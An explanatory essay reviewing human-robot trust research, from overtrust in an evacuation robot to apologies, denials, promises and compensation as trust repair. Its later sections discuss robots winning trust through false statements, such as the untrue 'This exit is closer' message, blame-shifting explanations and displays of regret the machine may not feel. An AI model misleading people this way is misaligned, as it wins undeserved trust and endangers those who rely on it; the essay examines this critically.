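If people learn from a machine's failures, they should be wary of a robot guide that has just got lost. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues tested this by faking a fire. Each of the 26 participants first followed a robot to a conference room, and the robot guided half of them badly. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one.

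While each participant sat behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 participants followed the robot, although the way they had come in was marked with exit signs.

In one variation of the experiment, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down, yet people still followed it in the emergency. They questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) quotes the researchers' conclusion that robots must work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". But people followed the robot even after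 an experimenter told them it had broken down, so a warning light may not stop them either.

The result of 26 out of 26 is less conclusive than it sounds, because only 13 of these people had seen the robot guide badly. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, all 13 would follow it about 5% of the time (0.8¹³). Participants also knew they were in an experiment, though not what it was about, and some may have doubted that the fire was real. Wagner, who helped run the study, acknowledges in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency. He knew of only one physical experiment by another group, which found that a robot influenced about 12% of evacuees to follow it.

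### Leaving the robot behind in a simulation

People were much less forgiving in virtual buildings. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of two computer-generated mazes and asked before each one whether they wanted a robot guide. The robot either led them straight to the exit, took a long detour or stopped in the wrong place. It behaved the same way in both mazes, although participants did not know this in advance.

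In one experiment, 106 people could earn a bonus of up to a dollar per maze by getting out quickly. In another, 129 people had to imagine an emergency in which they would survive only by getting out within a minute. The table covers the people who chose the robot for the first maze.

| Situation | Chose it again after good guidance | Chose it again after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 83% | 70% |
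| Imagined emergency | 97% | About 50% |

Bad guidance reduced the share of people who said they trusted the robot by 53% in both experiments, but in the bonus experiment most of them still chose it again. Some were curious, and others thought that a poor guide was better than none or that the robot would do better next time. Only about half of the participants named money as their main motive. A few had not noticed that the robot had performed badly, so it had not violated their expectations.

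People who gave up on a failing robot were right to, because it was about to fail again. Robinette and colleagues had also told participants in the emergency that about half of people survived without a robot, so those who left it behind had a reasonable alternative.

*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people followed the faulty robot in the smoke because they felt they were in danger, and perhaps because following it let them shift responsibility to it. Danger alone cannot explain the results, since people in the mazes abandoned the robot more readily when their imagined survival was at stake than when only money was. Imagined danger may affect people differently from smoke in a hallway, but people also chose in different ways. In the mazes they had time to think and answered a question about the robot, whereas in the smoke the robot was already pointing the way.

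*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2020) came closer to the original study, testing 480 people in a virtual office. A robot first guided each person to a meeting room, taking half of them through a pointless figure of eight on the way. An emergency then began, and participants had 40 seconds to get out. Either a robot led them to an exit or several robots stood along the route and pointed. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction.

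| Share who followed the robot's directions | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Robot leads, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Robots point, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Robots point, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

When a robot led the way in an emergency, its earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points without a crowd and 33 points with one. This suggests that a mistake matters more when people have someone else to follow, although with 60 people in each group the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. The robot's behaviour during the emergency also mattered. Even without a crowd, far more people followed robots that had made a mistake earlier but then led the way than followed robots that had guided well earlier but then only pointed.

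### Giving up on an algorithm

In the mazes, people were right to reject the failing robot, but a machine can make mistakes and still be the best choice. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied such cases in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In several experiments, people chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's or a person's forecasts of, for example, how well business students would do. Those who had watched the algorithm forecast and make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

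Later experiments show that this aversion has limits. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These people had generally not seen the algorithm fail, so this finding is compatible with the aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

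People may judge the same mistake differently because they have different mental models of machines and people. Suppose someone thinks that 90% of robot guides work properly and choose the right way 95% of the time, while the other 10% are broken and choose correctly only 20% of the time. She expects a new robot to be right 87.5% of the time. After one wrong turn, the probability that it works properly is

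0.9 × 0.05 ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 36%,

and she should expect its next choice to be right only about 47% of the time. Now suppose she thinks that every human guide is right 75% of the time. A wrong turn by a person tells her nothing new, so she still expects 75%. She started out preferring the robot and now prefers the person, although both made the same mistake.

In this invented example, her reasoning is sound as long as her beliefs about robots are true. The same reasoning would mislead her about a forecasting algorithm. Even the best forecaster is often wrong about something as uncertain as a student's career, so a wrong forecast is weak evidence that the algorithm is broken.

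### Why people follow one faulty machine and reject another

Whether someone should keep relying on a machine after it fails depends on how likely it is to be right next time and how good the alternatives are. In the example, the robot's 47% chance of being right would be slightly worse than the 50% chance of surviving without it in the virtual emergency, but better than guessing among three corridors. A person who rejects the robot in one building and follows it in another may therefore have the same opinion of it in both.

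This comparison cannot fully explain why participants followed the robot during the fake fire, because they had a good alternative. They knew the way they had come in, and it had exit signs. They may have thought the robot had information they lacked, such as where the fire was. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech Research Institute that people seem to believe such robots "know more about the world than they really do". The words "Emergency Guide Robot" on the robot's side would have encouraged this belief. Participants could also have concluded that the robot was bad at finding meeting rooms without doubting that it could find an exit.

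A failure in one task is a reason to distrust a machine in another only if the same cause could affect both. A robot that circles an office because its map is wrong may also lead people to a blocked exit. If it went to the wrong room because someone typed the wrong number, it may still be an excellent guide in a fire. The participants saw only the circling, which could have come from either cause, so they had no good way of telling how much to lower their trust, and with smoke in the hallway they had no time to find out.

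## Repairing trust after a robot's mistake

The robot guide that drove in circles could have explained why, apologised, promised to do better or denied that anything had gone wrong. Researchers call all of these responses trust repair, though only some of them give people information about the machine.

### What each repair should change

Robot researchers have mostly borrowed their repairs from studies of how people win back each other's trust. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, explain how apologies, denials and promises should work, and their earlier survey of the field, *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (2022), adds explanations. ("HRI" stands for human-robot interaction.) A robot can also offer compensation. After bringing the wrong box, a warehouse robot could respond in any of these ways:

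| Repair | What the robot might say | What the person should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | I'm sorry I brought the wrong box. | The robot accepts the blame and means well |
| Explanation | My sensor was badly calibrated. | The mistake had this particular cause |
| Denial | I picked the right box, so the fault lies elsewhere. | The robot is as good as she thought before |
| Promise | I'll get the right box next time. | The robot will behave differently in future |
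| Compensation | I'll fetch the right box and do one of yours as well. | She won't lose out by relying on the robot |

An apology can include several other ways of repairing trust. *AI Apology* (Harland, 2024) lists twelve components, among them taking responsibility, explaining what happened, offering to repair the damage and then repairing it. Harland also distinguishes two kinds of apology. One brings the machine's behaviour back into line with people's expectations, as when a robot says it will scan labels more carefully. The other brings people's expectations into line with the machine's behaviour, as when a robot says it cannot read torn labels. This second kind is a form of model reconciliation.

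### Apologies from a warehouse robot

Esterwood and Robert thought that people would accept a robot's apology only if it seemed sincere, and that it would seem sincere only to people who thought the robot could feel. Similarly, a promise should persuade only people who think the robot has intentions. They therefore predicted that repairs would work better on people who saw more capacity to feel or more agency in the robot.

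In an online test, 400 people each worked with a simulated warehouse robot. They first met the robot in a short training session and answered 6 questions about its agency and 11 about its experience. In the main task, the robot picked up ten boxes in turn. The participant compared the serial number on each box with the one on a monitor, then approved or rejected the box. A right decision earned a point and a wrong one lost a point.

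Participants were split into five groups of 80. For one group, the robot made no mistakes. For the other four, it brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. Depending on the group, it apologised each time, denied the mistake, promised to do better or said nothing. Participants rated their trust before and after each of these turns, and Esterwood and Robert analysed the change. The table shows how much more positive that change was for each extra point participants gave the robot for experience.

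| Robot's response | Effect of one extra point of experience | Difference from saying nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | |
| Apology | 0.44 | 0.29 (p = 0.025) |
| Denial | 0.32 | 0.17 (p = 0.147) |
| Promise | −0.01 | −0.16 (p = 0.276) |

Of two otherwise identical participants, the one who rates the robot's experience two points higher should trust it 0.30 points more if it says nothing after a mistake, and 0.88 points more if it apologises.

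Esterwood and Robert conclude that both apologies and denials work better when people see more experience, meaning the capacity to feel, in the robot. Their evidence for denials is that the estimate, 0.32, differs significantly from zero. But the estimate for saying nothing is also above zero, and the two estimates don't differ significantly. People who see feelings in a robot may be more forgiving whether or not it denies its mistake.

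Participants could also tell that the denial was false, because they had just seen that the serial numbers didn't match. In their review, Esterwood and Robert argue that a denial can work only if there is some doubt about what happened. Their experiment therefore can't show how well a denial works when the cause of a mistake is unclear.

The result for apologies is better evidence, but not strong. Esterwood and Robert tested three repairs against both experience and agency, and this was the only significant result of the six. With six independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%. They did check whether adding all six effects together improved their statistical model, and the improvement was narrowly significant (p = 0.04).

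The robot's agency made no detectable difference to how well any of the repairs worked. For apologies, the data are compatible with effects ranging from fairly large and negative to small and positive. Esterwood and Robert suggest that people may hold a robot with more agency more responsible for its mistakes, which would cancel out the advantage they had predicted.

The researchers excluded and replaced another 296 people, over 40% of everyone who took part, for failing attention checks. Excluding careless participants makes sense, but the results may not apply to people who pay little attention to a robot at work. If more people failed the checks in some groups than in others, the groups may also have differed in more than what the robot said.

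### A small effect on average

Results from other experiments conflict on which repairs work. In the 2022 review, apologies repaired trust in three studies, failed in two and made things worse in one. Explanations succeeded in one study and failed in five. Denials and promises each succeeded once and failed once.

*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert. The meta-analysis pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared robots' attempts to repair trust with no attempt. The attempts had a small but statistically significant effect, and apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood told Hindi that the effect was "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

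Explanations may have done well in the meta-analysis despite failing in five of six studies in the review because a small study can easily miss a small effect. An experiment with 40 people in each group has only about a 14% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by a common convention. Most experiments of that size would therefore find no significant effect even if the repair helped a little.

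The average effect can also be small because repairs work well in some situations and badly in others. In one study in the review, explanations helped less the more severe the mistake was. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust Recovery* (Kim, Cha and Jo, 2026) describes a plan to test whether a joke improves an apology after a minor error but backfires after a serious one.

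### When the robot should speak

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) found that when a robot tries to repair trust can matter as much as what it says. In the study, 319 participants followed a robot to a meeting room in a virtual office, and then a fire alarm went off. If the robot had gone straight to the room, 71% of people followed it to an exit, compared with 24% if it had taken a detour. The researchers then tested whether a message in a speech bubble could regain people's trust after a detour.

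| Message | When it appeared | More followers than with no message? |
|---|---|---|
| An apology for taking so long | On arrival at the room | Not significantly (p = 0.086) |
| A promise to guide better next time | On arrival at the room | Not significantly (p = 0.144) |
| The same apology | During the emergency | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| A promise to guide better this time | During the emergency | Yes (p < 0.001) |
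| "This exit is closer." | During the emergency | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| An empty speech bubble | During the emergency | Not significantly (p = 0.110) |

When the robot apologized or made a promise during the emergency, people followed it about as often as if it had never taken the detour. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "this time" may work better because it concerns a decision the person is facing, whereas "next time" may never come. They recommend that robots wait to address a mistake until they next need someone's trust.

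The evidence that later messages work better is stronger for promises than for apologies. The later promise worked significantly better than the earlier one (p = 0.003), but the two apologies did not differ significantly (p = 0.089). The researchers also excluded the 29% of people who could not identify the robot's message afterwards. People who ran straight for the exit sign during the emergency may never have read the speech bubble, and excluding them would make the later messages look more effective than they were.

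The 2022 review cites this experiment as evidence that promises work better soon after a mistake, but the experiment found the opposite. Waiting has a drawback, though, because the person doesn't know what went wrong until the robot explains it. A robot could report the problem at once, which helped in the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, and mention it again when it next asks someone to rely on it.

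The benefit of a repair can also take time to appear. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot refused a request for help because it was getting someone else out of the building, which the player could not see. It told half the players only that it was busy, and the others that it first had to help someone evacuate. It came back after 30 seconds. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

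| What the robot said | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was busy | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| It had to help someone evacuate | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but by the end trust had almost fully recovered, and the difference between the groups was significant. Webb and colleagues suggest that players first reacted emotionally to the refusal and thought about the reason later. Some of the benefit may have come from politeness, because "I'm busy" is a curt reply to someone fighting a fire.

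Players also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game, which did not show the same benefit. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. The two drops are almost the same size, but Webb and colleagues treat this result as further support because only the larger drop was statistically significant.

They also cite *When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) as evidence for well-timed explanations. That study grew out of the evacuation experiments and investigated why timing matters.

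### Broken promises

Trust is harder to repair when a robot keeps making mistakes. In an experiment that the University of Michigan describes, 240 people worked with a robot that responded to each mistake with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. By the third mistake, none of these fully restored its trustworthiness. People have good reason to discount a third apology when the robot did not improve after the first two.

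In Esterwood and Robert's warehouse experiment, however, apologies and denials seemed to keep working after repeated mistakes for people who thought the robot had a high capacity for experience. But letting the effects of the repairs change from one mistake to the next did not significantly improve the fit of their statistical model, so this is weak evidence that repairs keep working for such people.

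They also propose that people don't expect a robot to apologise, which would make an apology a pleasant surprise under expectancy violations theory. If that is why apologies work, their effect should wear off as apologetic robots become common.

Promises can work well at first. Thomas's *Robots who goof* describes an earlier study by Esterwood and Robert in which people rated a robot's benevolence and integrity higher after promises than after apologies or denials. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe another experiment, by Karli and others, in which a promise increased trust more than an explanation did.

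*Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) studied a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its non-verbal signals. When the robot promised to improve and then broke that promise, trust fell significantly compared with a general apology. In a follow-up, *Broken Trust*, a human actor took the robot's place, and the same kind of mismatch lowered people's trust in the human too.

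A promise is risky because the person can check whether the robot keeps it. The warehouse robot picked the right box 70% of the time. If its mistakes had come at random, a promise to make no more mistakes would have had about an 83% chance of failing within the next five boxes (1 − 0.7⁵). The robot should promise to improve only if someone has fixed the fault or it has changed how it works.

### Making up for the damage

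Unlike the other repairs, compensation gives the person something besides words. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment that compared compensation with apology, denial, explanation and silence. Participants worked on a task with a robot that repeatedly violated their trust, either by performing badly or by behaving immorally. Compensation was the most effective response, increasing people's trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing their discomfort.

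One reason may be that compensation makes it more sensible to rely on an unreliable robot. Suppose a delivery robot succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 5 points to its user and a failure costs her 10, so on average she gets

0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 point

each time she uses it, and she would do better without it. If the robot's owner pays her 5 points after every failure, the average becomes

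0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × (10 − 5) = +1 point.

If someone makes good the losses a robot's mistakes cause a user, she should now use the robot, although it fails as often as before. Her mental model of its reliability hasn't changed and doesn't need to. Trust cannot be repaired this way when nobody can make good the loss, as when a robot leads people to a blocked exit in a fire.

Sometimes the best way for a robot to compensate for a mistake is to undo it. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Lane and others in which robots restored more trust by correcting their own mistakes unprompted than by waiting for permission or ignoring the mistakes. A correction also gives the person some evidence about what the robot can do.

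Denying a mistake offers no remedy and usually no useful information. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which denial sometimes did worse than no repair.

### Harm by mistake and harm by choice

*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* also found that immoral behaviour did more damage than poor performance to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. Nagy (2023), in *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, gives a reason from research on people. Everyone slips up occasionally, so one clumsy act is weak evidence of a person's competence. But most people think an honest person wouldn't cheat at all, so they treat one dishonest act as proof of bad character.

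A robot can also harm someone by choice without being dishonest, because it has to weigh one goal against another. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared such a choice with a mistake. In their study, 44 students went on two simulated military missions with a partner who advised them on how to avoid explosives. The partner was a robot for half of the students and a human soldier for the other half. On each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead after the students had followed the partner's advice. After one mission's explosion, the partner said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. After the other, the partner said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

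*Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. These averages combine results for the human and robot partners, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Mistake | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
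| Mistake | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner blamed a weak sensor, all three ratings recovered significantly, and benevolence and integrity almost returned to their original levels. When it said it had chosen speed, only ability recovered, and benevolence fell further. Kox and colleagues conclude that trust is harder to repair after a choice than after an error.

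The wording may account for some of the difference. The partner that made a mistake admitted that it had failed to advise the participant correctly, which Kox says came close to an apology, while the partner that chose speed admitted no fault. Every mission also included an explanation, so some of the recovery might have happened without one.

The further drop in perceived benevolence is also not clearly a failed repair. Participants had probably assumed that their partner would put their safety first. They learned that it would accept some danger to them to save time, so they lowered their opinion of its goodwill. The explanation gave them a more accurate mental model and good reason to be careful the next time the partner was in a hurry.

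The recovery in perceived ability after the mistake is more puzzling. Kox had expected the weak-sensor explanation to hold it back, because a robot that can't detect one explosive may well miss the next. But after the explosion, participants may have feared something worse, such as a robot that couldn't detect explosives at all, and been reassured that the fault was limited. They might also have wrongly taken the admission itself as a sign of competence, though the sensor was no better than before.

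Trust in the firefighting robot recovered well after the explanation, even though it had also put its partner's interests second. It did so to rescue someone, whereas the military partner did so to save time. People may more readily accept a choice against their own interests if they agree with the reason, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

A robot's attempt to repair trust can add to the conflict if the robot denies having done anything wrong. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise to them. They were more likely to retaliate when the robot presented the act as deliberate and then denied it.

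### More trust in a robot that will fail again

Most of these experiments count a repair as successful if trust goes up. But the warehouse robot was about to repeat its mistake whatever it had said, so a more persuasive apology might have lowered a participant's score. Someone who checked every box could score 10 points, while someone who trusted the robot enough to approve every box would have scored only 4, gaining 7 points and losing 3.

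Whether an attempt to repair trust should succeed depends on how much the person learns from it about the robot. In the invented example of the robot guide, someone who has seen one wrong turn thinks there is a 36% chance that the robot works properly and a 47% chance that its next choice will be right. Suppose the robot now apologises. If both working and broken robots apologise after every mistake, she learns nothing from the apology, and both figures should stay the same.

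Now suppose it reports that someone had typed in the wrong room number. Assume that 80% of working robots would report this after a wrong turn, but only 20% of broken ones. The probability that the robot works properly is then

0.36 × 0.8 ÷ (0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.2) ≈ 69%,

and she should expect its next choice to be right about 72% of the time. Here her trust should rise, because working robots are more likely than broken ones to give this report. If the manufacturer programmed every robot to blame a typing error, the report would be as empty as the apology.

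Manufacturers might be tempted to have robots give whichever explanation restores the most trust, whether or not it is true. Webb and colleagues describe a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the robot restored the most trust by blaming external factors and the least by blaming its own integrity. In the evacuation experiment, the message "This exit is closer" worked well, although the marked exit was about equally far away. Participants had 30 seconds to get out, so they could hardly have checked the claim, and none did.

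A fair test of a trust repair would therefore need two kinds of robot, one that has fixed its fault and one that hasn't. Each would say whatever it truthfully could about the mistake, and participants would bet on whether it would get the next box right. A good repair would make people bet more on the robot that had fixed its fault and less on the other. A repair that raised bets on both equally would improve their reputation without helping people predict what the robots would do.

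### Whether a robot should seem to feel regret

Apologies worked better on people who saw more experience (the capacity to feel) in the warehouse robot, so Esterwood and Robert suggest that designers could encourage this impression. They cite studies in which a robot's friendly manner, or a description of its hunger and fear, made people more likely to think it could feel. They did not test whether encouraging this impression would improve an apology, because they measured how much experience people saw in their robot but did not try to change it.

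They also acknowledge that such a design could be deceptive. Some scholars argue that robots cannot have emotions and that it is dishonest to encourage people to think they do. Esterwood and Robert add that an effective apology could lead people to trust a robot that can't do any better. These objections are separate because a robot could mislead people about its feelings even if it had fixed its fault and deserved more trust, and it could win undeserved trust without mentioning feelings at all.

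A defender of robot apologies could reply that "sorry" is often just good manners. When a recorded announcement apologises for a late train, passengers don't think the loudspeaker feels regret. Esterwood and Robert describe an apology as a social ritual that shows respect and restores expectations. If people take a robot's apology in the same way, it doesn't give them a false belief.

The warehouse experiment counts against this defence. If the apology were only a ritual, it should have worked about equally well whether or not people thought the robot could feel. Instead, it seems to have worked best on those who attributed the most feeling to the robot, who were also the most mistaken if it felt nothing. But as with other questionnaires about robot minds, some participants may have said the robot had feelings without really believing it.

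A sad face is harder to defend as good manners, since its main purpose is to show a feeling. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair*, gave a four-legged robot such a face. Thirty people worked with it on two construction-based tasks, fetching bricks and counting them. When the robot failed, it looked sad, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44% of their lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. The researchers compared each person's trust before and after the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it.

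Ratings of how well the robot communicated recovered the most, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. People therefore did not treat the robot's display of sadness as full proof that it would do better, so the display is less dangerous than it might seem.

There is also a practical argument for expressing regret. In an earlier experiment that Kox describes, explanations restored trust significantly only when the machine also said it was very sorry. If people ignore an accurate explanation because it sounds cold, they may give up on a machine that would have served them well. But this argument applies only to machines that people would do well to keep using, and a manufacturer has just as much reason to make a bad machine sound sorry.

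Chalmers's vocabulary for language models suggests a way for a robot's statement of regret to be true. A robot could have "quasi-regret" if it registers its mistake, gives it weight and acts differently because of it. By that standard, a robot that corrects its map after getting lost could say that it regrets the detour, but one that plays a recording and keeps the old map could not. A listener may still take "regret" to mean that the robot feels bad.

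Designers can avoid this by leaving feelings out. Most of the components on Harland's list, such as taking responsibility, explaining the cause and repairing the damage, don't require them. The warehouse robot could say that it brought the wrong box because tape covered part of the label, and that it will put boxes with covered labels aside for the participant to check. If Kox's earlier result holds more widely, this explanation would restore less trust than the same words with an expression of regret, but it would tell the participant which boxes to check.
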